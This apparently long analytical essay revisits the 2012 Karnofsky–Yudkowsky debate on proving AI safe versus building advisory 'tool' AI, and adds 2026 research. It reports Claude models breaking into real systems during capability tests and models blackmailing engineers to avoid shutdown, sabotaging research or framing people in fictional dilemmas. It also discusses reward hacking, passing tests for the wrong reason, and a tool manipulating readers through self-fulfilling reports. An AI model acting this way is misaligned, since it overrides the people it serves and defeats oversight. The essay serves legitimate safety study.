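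The theorem guarantees that the system will settle down, but every starting point leads to the same final state, which depends on F and could be far from the system's original goals. Goertzel did not promise "absolute guarantees", and wrote that nobody would fully solve the problem in a general and realistic way. He was also less worried than the institute about where such a system might drift. In a passage that *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) quotes, he says he sees no rational reason to expect megalomania, and that his intuition points toward something compassionate.

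### Karnofsky's hundred experts

Karnofsky imagined a case favourable to the institute, in which it has built an AGI and has a formal argument, which it considers airtight, that the machine's utility function is Friendly. One hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people have checked the argument. The institute then switches the machine on and lets it reshape the world. Even then, Karnofsky put the chance at more than 90 per cent that the outcome would be about as bad as one produced by an unfriendly AI, though he said he had no tight argument for this.

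He illustrated his thinking with a comment by Wei Dai, a Less Wrong contributor. Dai was afraid that someone would offer a proof that a design was safe, and that either the proof or its formal definition of "safety" would turn out to be wrong. Dai wrote that this "happens a lot in cryptography", even after decades of research into how to do such proofs.

A cryptographic security proof typically shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. The proof covers only attackers with the abilities listed in its definition of security. If that definition leaves out timing, an attacker who measures how long a computer takes to decrypt messages might recover the key without contradicting the proof. Cryptographers find such gaps when people attack their schemes, and can then improve the definitions. Dai expected that proofs about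 AGI would be much more error-prone, and that there would not be decades in which to correct them.

Karnofsky thought Dai's comment understated the danger. The formal definition might fail to capture the values the programmers had in mind, or it might capture them exactly and those values might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. The AGI might also have a good goal but a faulty model of the world, and the fault might not appear until the AGI had greatly changed its surroundings. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in the definition, the values or the model would probably be fatal.

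His argument rested on the belief that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He called the institute's plan "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory". Engineers sometimes get a complicated design right at the first attempt, as with the verified chips that Yudkowsky admired, partly because they have decades of experience with earlier chips. The designers of a first AGI would lack such experience.

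### What the proof was for

In his June 2012 response, *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky denied that proving a machine's self-modification stable would guarantee safety. With such a proof the AI "might work", he wrote, but without any proofs "doom is guaranteed". He suspected that Karnofsky was attacking a caricature in which the institute flees from life's uncertainty into mathematics, and thought Goertzel might have invented it.

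An AI that changes its own code a million times, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, might need proof that each change is safe, because small risks accumulate. If each change independently has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the risk from each change must be below about one in 100 million.

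Ordinary testing can't establish a figure that low. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a failure rate as high as about 3/n is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Someone would need around 300 million tests without a failure to show that one kind of change was safe enough. This is the strongest argument for the institute's interest in proof. The argument assumes that nobody can notice a bad change and undo it, so it is much less persuasive if people inspect the machine every few changes.

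Proving that an AI's goals will stay stable does not make it safe if the goals are bad. Yudkowsky agreed that safety depends mostly on "proving the right thing". He thought the vast majority of goals that look acceptable at first and could be proved stable would still kill everyone. He considered Karnofsky's 90 per cent estimate of the risk too low for a team that put all its effort into checking a proof. He objected to the figure only for a team that had worked hard on choosing what to prove and had given the AI some way to detect errors in its own goals.

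He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that so many sensible people on that team would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated but that their complexity is finite, since the brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions. The problem would therefore contain deep and subtle traps, but not an endless number.

A finite supply of flaws can still be too large to deal with. One commenter pointed out that hackers had recently chained together 14 bugs to break into Google's Chrome browser, a finite program that doesn't rewrite itself. Yudkowsky also said he would be "pretty relaxed" if humanity had 200 years to solve the problem and no penalty for guessing wrong. But a chance to try again after a wrong guess is the kind of feedback that Karnofsky said the plan lacked.

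Karnofsky's figure of 90 per cent is still hard to justify. He and Dai named four ways to fail: a faulty proof, a definition that misses the intended values, intended values that are themselves disastrous, and a bad model of the world. If the four are independent and equally likely, each must have a 44 per cent chance of happening for the overall chance of failure to reach 90 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the overall chance is only 34 per cent. Karnofsky gave no reason to prefer the higher figure, though he expected there were other failures he hadn't thought of. Yudkowsky gave no calculation for his "guaranteed" doom either. Karnofsky's conclusion that nobody should rely on theory alone does not depend on his figure, because even 34 per cent would be an intolerable risk to take with the whole world.

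In his July reply, Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added reasons of his own. An AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its picture of what the world is made of. Perhaps nobody would be altruistic enough to build a Friendly AI when they could build one that made them king of the universe. The idea might even be incoherent, since there was no existing example of a mind that stably optimises the world according to a set of preferences.

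But Muehlhauser thought Karnofsky's objection depended on his proposal for tool AI. If tool AI was not safer, the objection was only that Friendliness theory could reduce the risk but not eliminate it, which the institute had always said. Muehlhauser had a point, because lowering the chance of disaster from near certainty to 90 per cent would be very valuable if nothing better was available. However, Goertzel had described another possible source of feedback besides tool AI two years earlier.

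### Experiments with early systems

Goertzel wanted developers to build early AGI systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers. Researchers would study how these systems thought and how ethically they behaved, and work toward a theory of both in the usual scientific way. Humanity would then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, and by then it would know much more than it did in 2010. He thought most AI researchers would find this plan sensible.

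Karnofsky described a more specific experiment in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. He supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation of AIXI, the researcher Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. The programmers would have the system print its plan instead of acting, and question it about the plan's effects. They would adjust its goal until the plan looked safe, then carry the plan out by other means. They would automate more of the process only after the system had produced many good plans. Karnofsky claimed that this would be better than developing Friendliness theory before anyone had a working AGI.

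Yudkowsky answered that the experiment could not start without more theory. AIXI's formula scores only what the machine senses, so the programmers had no way to give it a goal about the outside world. He illustrated this with gliders, small moving patterns in a very simple simulated universe called Life. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knew how to specify a machine that could learn how that universe works and would still aim to make gliders rather than make its sensors report them. Developers today partly avoid this difficulty by telling language models in ordinary words what they want, but reward hacks still occur.

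The institute also worried that an early system might rapidly become much more capable. According to Goertzel, people who accepted the Scary Idea thought there was too great a risk that one of his artificial toddlers would undergo such a "hard takeoff". In Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, Fermi knew in advance which layer would start the chain reaction, but nobody had a similar calculation for AGI.

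Developers have since experimented with many generations of increasingly capable models without starting a hard takeoff. Some experiments have nonetheless had effects outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside contractor's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. All these models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards so that the testers could measure their capabilities.

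Anthropic blamed both its operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. These incidents support the institute's general concern that people can misjudge how well they have confined an experiment, though not the prediction of a sudden rise in intelligence. Anthropic discovered its mistakes and changed its practices, as Goertzel and Karnofsky would have hoped, but people can learn this way only while the mistakes are small enough to survive.

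### Safety by training and testing

AI companies now pursue safety mostly by training models and then testing them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more detailed attempts. Anthropic had found that its own and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

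| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with the AI explaining its values as it resists | about 3% |
| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

In the training conversations, a person was tempted to break a rule or escape oversight and the AI only gave advice, while in the tests the AI itself was tempted and could act. The last and most surprising result was that training on this advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on cases resembling the test. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as the rate rose to 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer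 to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although many of the stories were simply about difficult conversations. In smaller models, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

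Goertzel would have reason to be pleased with these results. The researchers found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour taught ethics better than showing the behaviour alone, which nobody had derived from theory. But they also saw what the institute had long feared, a system passing a test for the wrong reason. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits, so it made the underlying problem harder to detect without removing much of it.

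Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on their tests of misconduct, but they say their audits can't rule out situations in which it would choose a catastrophic action. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't know whether the methods will work on much more capable models. Even after 1,000 tests without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would still be plausible, which means 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the rate could be higher if the uses differ from the tests.

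*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey 2026) is more pessimistic. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, on the team that studies what happens inside its models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results if some kinds of training carry over to new situations and most do not. Developers would then have to find out by trial which kinds carry over, without being able to test the situations that matter most.

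Lindsey also reports that the team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how neural networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A full understanding would have been the closest equivalent to inspecting Deep Blue's code. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable check, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

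Experiment has become very efficient where researchers can measure a fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and used the test scores to improve the method. The best methods also worked on new tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is the kind of feedback loop Karnofsky wanted, but it needs a good test for the fault. An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power to misbehave would pass every test given before then. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay written first for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers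 most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

### What machines can now prove

Proving things has become much easier since 2012. AI systems now write long mathematical proofs, and software such as Lean checks every step. This largely removes one of Wei Dai's two fears, that the proof itself would contain a mistake. It does little about the other, because a proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the definitions, not that the definition of "safe" matches what people mean by the word. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture states before anyone proves it, but there is no agreed statement of what it would mean for an AGI to be safe, so Yudkowsky's problem of choosing what to prove remains.

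Some researchers are trying to prove narrower things. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a model of the world, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI will stay within them, at least with some guaranteed probability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists several similar approaches, including extracting part of what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code that people can verify. This won't work for everything a network has learned. The agenda compares the limit to that of a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but not one for the way she recognises her mother.

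Much of the difficulty lies in modeling the world, because a guarantee is only as reliable as the model behind it. According to the agenda, such models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI should learn its own model from experience while building a simplified version that software can check, with a measure of how far the two differ. This approach, still mostly a proposal, would let the guarantees improve as the AI learned more and would partly combine proof with experiment.

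*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a machine-checked guarantee about the software around an AI. The guarantee makes no assumption about the AI's goals or intelligence. The AI may request any action from a defined list, and the proof shows that the surrounding program will never let a forbidden one through. If the rule were that no email could be sent without a person's approval, the proof would hold however clever the AI was, but the AI could still write an email that misled the person into approving it.

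The guarantee also depends on an explicit assumption that events in the mathematical model match what happens in the real system. This is a modest version of Goertzel's point about physics. Such an assumption can fail, as it did in the 2026 hacking tests, when the testers wrongly thought the models had no route to the internet.

Proof has made the least progress on self-modification, the institute's main reason for wanting proofs. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. According to *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), developers of practical systems built on language models have abandoned such proofs as intractable. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes its own source code, tests the new versions on benchmarks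 and keeps the ones that do well. A higher score may show that a new version is better at programming, but not that it is still safe.

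## The tool AI proposal and the institute's reply

Karnofsky thought people could learn about AGI more safely if they built it to give advice and took any action themselves. He called this kind of AI a "tool" and contrasted it with the "agent" the institute wanted to design. His second main objection in 2012 was that the institute had ignored the difference. He had been arguing for tools since 2011, and a later essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, traces the idea to his discussion with Tallinn.

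### Google Maps and the missing motive

Google Maps plans routes far better than most people can, but it doesn't drive the car. It compares several routes, scores each one by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, or ignore the advice.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first step, which is to calculate from a fixed set of data which action would maximize some quantity. In the second step, an agent takes that action, while a tool shows a person what the action is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also produce a high value. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software and replace the instruction to act with an instruction to display. IBM's Watson, for example, gave its answers aloud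 on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

Karnofsky argued that a tool would have no motive to deceive anyone. Omohundro's chess robot acts to raise its own score, so it has a reason to hide its plans from people if doing so would help. A tool works out what would make P large and then displays the result, but neither step instructs it to make P large. Karnofsky considered it a "category error" to describe such a program as wanting something. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deception.

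Karnofsky distinguished his tool from the oracles the institute had already discussed, which were AIs that only answer questions. He had come across two versions of an oracle. One was an unfriendly agent that people keep in a box and try to control by force. The other was an agent with a goal carefully designed to make it want to answer helpfully, and he thought that goal would probably be as hard to write as a Friendly one. A tool would have no goal to pursue, so people would not need to confine it.

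The closest thing to a discussion of tools that Karnofsky had found was *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008). Yudkowsky argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think. It must choose what to learn and pick one answer from an enormous number of possibilities. He said people overlook this because answering "7:30" when someone asks the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, even though they had to buy a watch and learn as infants how to look at it. Karnofsky found the argument vague. He objected that ordinary software also picks good answers from huge numbers of possibilities and can still just display them. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser said he thought the tool argument was wrong, but he conceded that the institute had not answered it clearly in writing.

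Karnofsky expected a tool to be useful for safety research too. People could ask it about Friendliness, and its help might make all earlier work on the subject unnecessary. They could also give it a utility function they were considering for an agent and see which plans ranked highest. If the best plan for preventing suffering was to kill everyone, the tool would show them that plan without carrying it out. He accepted that tools would be dangerous, but thought them much safer than agents, even agents designed with the best theory of Friendliness anyone could reasonably hope for. He therefore believed that the institute was promoting the riskier approach by encouraging people to build Friendly agents.

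### The program in the emails

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, had already discussed the idea in more detail. Tallinn had not considered that a very powerful AI might appear suddenly without having improved itself. Karnofsky compared this to arithmetic, where machines overtook people almost overnight once people knew how to make them run a procedure that people already understood. Similarly, if scientists worked out how the human mind turns data into predictions, they could run the same method on better hardware with far more data.

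On 18 May 2011 he sketched a program that would do this:

1. Read the user's request and turn it into a rule for scoring outcomes.
2. Take an action from a fixed list of all possible actions, and predict what would happen if someone carried it out.
3. Score the predicted outcome, and remember the action if its score is the highest so far.
4. Do the same for every other action on the list.
5. Report the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

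Karnofsky thought only the prediction in step 2 went beyond what people and computers could already do. He asked Tallinn which part worried him, and Tallinn said it was the prediction.

This one step would need most of the abilities of an AGI, because it would have to predict the effects of any action at all. Tallinn called it a "rug" that hid all the potential problems. He asked what the machine would do with a very hard question, such as whether some program will ever stop running. He also asked how its makers could be sure that working out the answer would have no harmful side effects, since the machine might understand physics better than they did. He had suggested on the phone that it might turn the whole planet into computing hardware.

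Karnofsky could not see where such behaviour would come from. A person can think through the consequences of several actions without taking any of them, and computers already applied complex formulas to complex data without interfering in the world. He seems right about a program that only evaluates a formula, since nothing in the calculation, however long, would make the computer try to acquire more computers. Tallinn's worry is more serious if the machine has to decide how to investigate a question, for instance by writing new programs or choosing what to test. Nobody had shown that general prediction was possible without such decisions.

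Tallinn suspected that Karnofsky's system was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was worse than people at something crucial such as programming, or an oracle in disguise that looked safe because they were imagining it doing limited jobs. Karnofsky said the system could be superhuman at nearly everything and still be unable to improve its own method of prediction. He argued that the human method had evolved through millions of years of trial and error in the real world, which a machine could not easily repeat. Tallinn replied that human thinking was a recent product of evolution, which had worked with unsuitable materials and selected for the survival of genes rather than for good reasoning. He expected an AGI to find many easy improvements. Karnofsky granted that some of this was valid, and concluded that there was a substantial chance the system could improve its method and a substantial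 chance it couldn't.

### Turning a tool into an agent

Even a tool that works perfectly can become part of an agent. Tallinn pointed out that someone could write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and carries it out. In his example, the program keeps querying the tool for the best data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would "probably though not definitely" turn his tool into an agent. He doubted that a program that could only send data would achieve as much as a healthy, well-funded person, though he thought the arguments that it would overpower people were probably right. He called an early version of the tool "enormously dangerous" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about someone using it to take over the world than about someone attaching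 a loop.

Tallinn also thought rivals would be under great pressure to add the loop. If several groups had such systems, each would want its own to predict as well as possible, sabotage the others, and wait for people as little as possible. Suppose a system needs one second to produce a plan and a person needs ten minutes to read it. The system is then idle more than 99.8 per cent of the time, and a rival that skips the reading can produce about 600 plans in the time the careful group takes to produce and read one.

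Karnofsky expected the race to end before it got that far, because the first reckless owner would probably win. In that owner's place, he would have the tool design superweapons straight away. He would be afraid to let it rewrite itself beyond recognition and act on its own, especially if he had read the institute's warnings, and he would not trust a theory of Friendliness to make this safe. In 2012 he argued more generally that someone who releases an AGI as an agent to gain power is already ignoring common sense about safety, and is unlikely to slow down to apply the institute's theory. Stopping such people would require security measures that Friendliness theory would not supply.

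That is a good answer about reckless people, but the pressure Tallinn described also affects careful ones. A group that would prefer to read every plan might stop if it believed a less careful rival was about to overtake it. That group would have good reason to want a theory of how to build a safe agent, and Karnofsky did not explain why the institute's work would be useless to such a group.

Others had told Karnofsky that AGI would almost certainly come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He rejected both claims. He argued that self-improving software had not led to many explosions so far, and that people could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and end up with a better tool. He also expected that any program able to make itself generally smarter would already be smart enough to be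 extremely useful as a tool.

He argued in the emails that a chess program can teach itself by trial and error because its makers know the rules and can simulate the game, but nobody could simulate the whole world that way. To tell whether a change to the code made a program more intelligent in general, he thought, its makers would first have to understand what general intelligence is, and by then they could build the tool directly. This requirement turned out to be too strict, since developers have since produced quite general systems without that understanding, by training them on enormous amounts of text. But his conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the requirement, because a system could still be useful for giving advice before it could improve itself without help.

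Another objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that gathering data is a way of acting on the world. Karnofsky replied that his definition takes the data as fixed. Programmers might allow a few simple actions they knew to be safe, such as searching Google. If more data would help, the tool could display what it needed and why, and people could decide whether to collect it. Once a kind of request had proved reliable, they could stop reviewing it, one step and one field at a time. This would slowly turn the tool into something like Tallinn's loop, but people would have evidence about each step before they gave up control of it.

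### The expertise a tool would need

Yudkowsky published *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* in June 2012, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and did not rule out building one. He first argued that building one safely would take almost the same people and skills as building a Friendly agent.

Both machines would need a model of the world, and someone would have to make sure that each could identify, within that model, the user whose wishes it was supposed to serve. Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that an expert in using machine learning to sell oranges could not help to sell bananas. If the machine never rewrote itself, the team could skip the mathematics of self-modification, but he considered that only one part of the work. Yudkowsky had the impression that Tallinn accepted Karnofsky's claim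 that the institute's skills would be irrelevant to a tool, and he wanted to reject it clearly. Tallinn had in fact disputed the claim in the emails, arguing that the institute's work would make it more likely that safety-conscious developers built such a system, and would give them useful safety methods.

He also doubted that a tool could replace the experts by working out Friendliness for them. To answer "What AI should we build?" correctly, an AI would already have to understand what people mean by "should". He didn't call this impossible, since human philosophers make progress on such questions. But he didn't see how programmers could write such an AI and know that its answers were right without knowing the answers themselves.

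The argument about shared skills is partly persuasive. If people rely on a program for plans that affect the whole world, someone needs to look for its hidden flaws, even if the program only displays the plans. But the argument supports the team the institute hoped to hire more than the research the institute had done. Karnofsky replied that if AGI came from something like ordinary software development, its safety would depend largely on how careful its developers were, and it was unclear what a separate group of Friendliness specialists could add.

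Karnofsky had said it bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing about tool AI. Yudkowsky answered that so many people had proposed their own obvious solution that the institute could not discuss them all. Kurzweil, for example, wanted to merge people with machines, and Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they perceive. He said tool AI had not been the obvious solution to pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, or to Demis Hassabis, who was then running an AGI start-up. The leading AI textbook, he added, discussed the risks for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. One commenter replied that the researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins did consider it the most likely approach.

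This is a reasonable defence against the charge of negligence, but it is irrelevant to whether the proposal would work. Karnofsky agreed that the institute could not answer every possible idea, but thought it should anticipate the stronger ones.

Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that software normally makes suggestions. Computers move data around in memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without a person's approval, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the software that interacts with them and forget the rest. According to Yudkowsky, programmers usually leave people out because human advice costs too much or adds too little, and they include people mainly where machines can't yet do the job.

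These examples refute Karnofsky's broad claim in the emails that pretty much all software works like Google Maps, but they are weaker evidence against his prediction about AGI. He had said that people connect software to the world only once they are very confident that it is safe. A car's fuel system fits that description, because engineers know in advance what its adjustments to the fuel mixture can do. The trading programs count more against his prediction, because they show that people may let software act on its own when waiting for a person means losing to a competitor.

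### Why a planner can't check every action

Karnofsky's program goes through a list of all possible actions, which no real computer could do. If a plan had 20 steps with ten options at each, there would be 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Real planners look only at the options that seem promising, so their answers depend partly on how they search.

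Yudkowsky explained this with A* search, a standard method for finding routes. For each partial route, the program adds the distance covered so far, g, to an estimate of the distance remaining, h, and extends the route with the lowest total. If h never overestimates the true distance, the method finds the shortest route. A faster version multiplies h by a number w greater than 1, which makes the program head more directly for the destination. The result can then be up to w times as long as the shortest route. With w = 1.5, the program might return a route of 150 kilometres when the shortest is 100, and which route it returns within that limit depends on the details of the search.

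Planning a route on a map is comparatively easy, because the straight-line distance gives a decent estimate of how far is left. There is no perfect measure of how far a scrambled Rubik's Cube is from its solution, even though a computer can count the moves in any solution it is shown. By Yudkowsky's account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in at most 20. People did this by developing original mathematics and writing programs that search in a different way, not by running the brain's natural way of planning a bit faster. A tool meant to outdo humanity at such problems would have to be able to do the same, so Yudkowsky rejected the idea that one simple prediction method copied from the brain would be enough.

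This is the best reply to the 2011 emails because it shows how much Karnofsky had left out of a program he thought was nearly complete. The machine would be much more like a researcher than a calculator, and its makers would have less control over its answers than the scoring rule suggests. However, a search can be imperfect without being deceptive. The faster version of A* may send a driver on a detour, but never to influence the driver. A program can do that only if it takes account of the person who reads its answer.

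### Explaining a plan to a person

Yudkowsky thought the last step of Karnofsky's program, reporting the best action, was one of the hardest, though it looks like the easiest. The full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because it produces a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein folds into the right shape.

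After enough answers that they have to take on faith, the users will probably ask for plans they can understand. Now the program has to choose its words by their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. Suppose the program looks for a report that is accurate and leads to the disease being gone at the lowest cost. It might consider these:

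- "Take this drug for a year." The patient recovers, at a cost of $5,000.
- "Have this operation." The patient recovers, at a cost of $20,000.
- "You will die soon, whatever you do." The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cost is zero and the forecast was correct.

The third report scores highest. The program has no goal of harming the patient and its report contains nothing false, but the forecast came true only because the patient read it. The prices are invented, and in real life the programmers would notice this failure and change the rule. Yudkowsky argued that the new rule would have its own loophole. If the program scored its reports only by how good the outcome was, it might give people false information that led them to a good outcome.

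In May 2012, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's reply, Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute at Oxford had reached a similar conclusion in *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong 2012). He considered an AI that people ask for plans to prevent human suffering. He expected it to produce a very long list of ways to kill everybody, followed by a very long list of ways to lobotomise them, and the good plans might not appear at all. Karnofsky's supporters might instead picture a list of two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases, from which people choose the second. Armstrong thought the AI would still be valuable, because people could keep correcting its understanding of the request until an acceptable plan came near the top.

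But this works only if people understand what they are reading. The most efficient plan would consist of instructions to fund a certain laboratory or send a certain email to a politician. The words "kill all humans" would not appear in it, and people would depend on the AI's summary to learn what the instructions led to. Armstrong concluded that a rule for writing good summaries would take the place of the Friendly utility function, and would be about as hard to get right. People couldn't ask the tool for several summaries and pick the most accurate, because they would not know what was being summarized. They could train the tool on small problems where they knew the answer, but this would not guarantee accurate summaries of plans that change the whole future.

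Yudkowsky and Armstrong between them described several rules that might go wrong:

| The program favours a report if... | A report that could win |
|---|---|
| it is accurate and the problem disappears cheaply | a forecast that makes itself come true |
| it leads to a good outcome | a false statement that gets people to act |
| it makes the reader happy | advice that persuades the reader to take drugs |
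| people in the future agree that it was a good summary | a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree |
| it fits a fixed definition of a good summary | a plan that sacrifices whatever the definition leaves out |

Armstrong also considered a plan that began by killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. An agent could start work on it directly, but people following a tool's plan would become suspicious after the second death and stop. The plan would therefore fail, so the tool would not rank it highly. But Armstrong concluded that the plans it did rank highly would be ones people could not stop, or would not want to stop until it was too late. Many of them would also involve using the AI again, since a superintelligent AI is a very useful resource. He judged a tool to be only slightly safer than an agent.

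Most of this assumes that the program chooses its output for the effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's program does not do. His program chooses the action A with the highest expected P *if someone carries out A*, and then displays it. Armstrong's version chooses the report R with the highest expected P *if someone reads R*, so persuasiveness affects the choice only in Armstrong's version. A commenter on *Tools versus agents* made nearly the same distinction, writing that a tool isn't trying to produce output that maximises P and only has to report correctly which plans would.

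In the disease example, a program of the first kind might still rank killing the patient as the easiest way to end the disease. It would display that result, and the patient would change the settings. It would not evaluate the discouraging forecast as an option, because it scores treatments rather than sentences.

Karnofsky had a good answer to the charge that tools would try to manipulate their users, although it works best for plans as simple as a route or a prescription. The same few lines of code can draw any route, but no fixed code can explain every possible plan about medicine, politics and engineering. A general tool would therefore need some way to judge which explanation gives people a true picture. It would then be choosing its reports by their effect on the reader, and the problems in the table would return. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might design a planner whose reasoning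 people could read directly, without any calculation about what they would understand, but he expected this to be hard.

### The AIXI exchange

Yudkowsky had complained that people describe safe AI in English and never in mathematics. He wrote that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was "just more English." In the comments, Karnofsky tried to address this complaint by describing a tool based on AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter had specified in equations. Yudkowsky had praised Hutter for specifying AIXI so exactly that, after talking to people from the institute, Hutter could see that it would kill its users and seize control of its reward button.

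AIXI receives a stream of inputs, some of which count as rewards, and outputs actions. To predict what comes next, it considers every computer program that would have produced its inputs so far. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so one of 1,000 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 1,010 bits. AIXI then picks the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, averaged over all these programs. LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* explains that this model separates the reasoner from the world, with only inputs and actions passing between them. A real computer, however, is part of the world it studies. Yudkowsky joked that AIXI might drop an anvil on its own head because it doesn't know that its thinking happens there.

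In Karnofsky's proposed experiment, AIXI would print its plan and answer questions about it instead of acting. To avoid the trouble with explanations, he specified that fixed procedures with no utility function would print the plan and answer the questions.

Yudkowsky argued that nobody could give AIXI a goal about the outside world, and that nobody could understand its plans either. The programs inside AIXI might represent the world as atoms, as quantum fields or as something no person has thought of, and its final prediction combines many of these programs. The plan is a sequence of output signals, with no labels to show what each is for.

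Even simple questions about a plan would be hard for the AI to answer. Suppose someone asks for a way to rescue their grandmother from a burning house, and one plan would also destroy her music collection. People who ask about a plan's effects mean the effects they care about, so the AI would need information about what matters to them, including the music. If it listed every effect instead, down to changes in its own files, the list would be too long to read. Google Maps has a small version of this problem. Its designers could decide in advance that drivers care about time and distance because that covers nearly every trip.

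A commenter thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated, and argued that people could extract and study the programs with the greatest weight. These would be hard to read because they are as short as possible, but they would not be deliberately obscure. People could also give the machine all of Wikipedia as input and have it predict future versions, which would describe many effects of its actions in ordinary language. The first idea leaves much of Yudkowsky's problem unsolved, because the shortest program that reproduces the world might describe only particles, and someone would still have to find the people among them. The second is ingenious, but it would reveal only what future editors had noticed and were free to write down.

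Karnofsky replied that he had meant AIXI only as an unusually precise example, not as a recommendation. He accepted that Yudkowsky's problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but he thought software developers solved them all the time. Google Maps has limited inputs, and nobody could make sense of a printout of its calculations, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and displays them on a map that anyone can read. He asked why developers should find it easier to prove an AGI safe in advance than to build a good display and keep improving the program.

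Yudkowsky distrusted arguments by comparison. He called them "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a favourite comparison and insists that AI must turn out the same way. Hanson compared AI to the industrial revolution, Kurzweil to the steady improvement of computer chips, and Karnofsky to Google Maps. Yudkowsky preferred to discuss one specific design at a time and work out what it would do. He also offered a less convenient comparison than Google Maps, the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films people would like. It blended 107 different methods, and he thought it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out, but neither man had checked.

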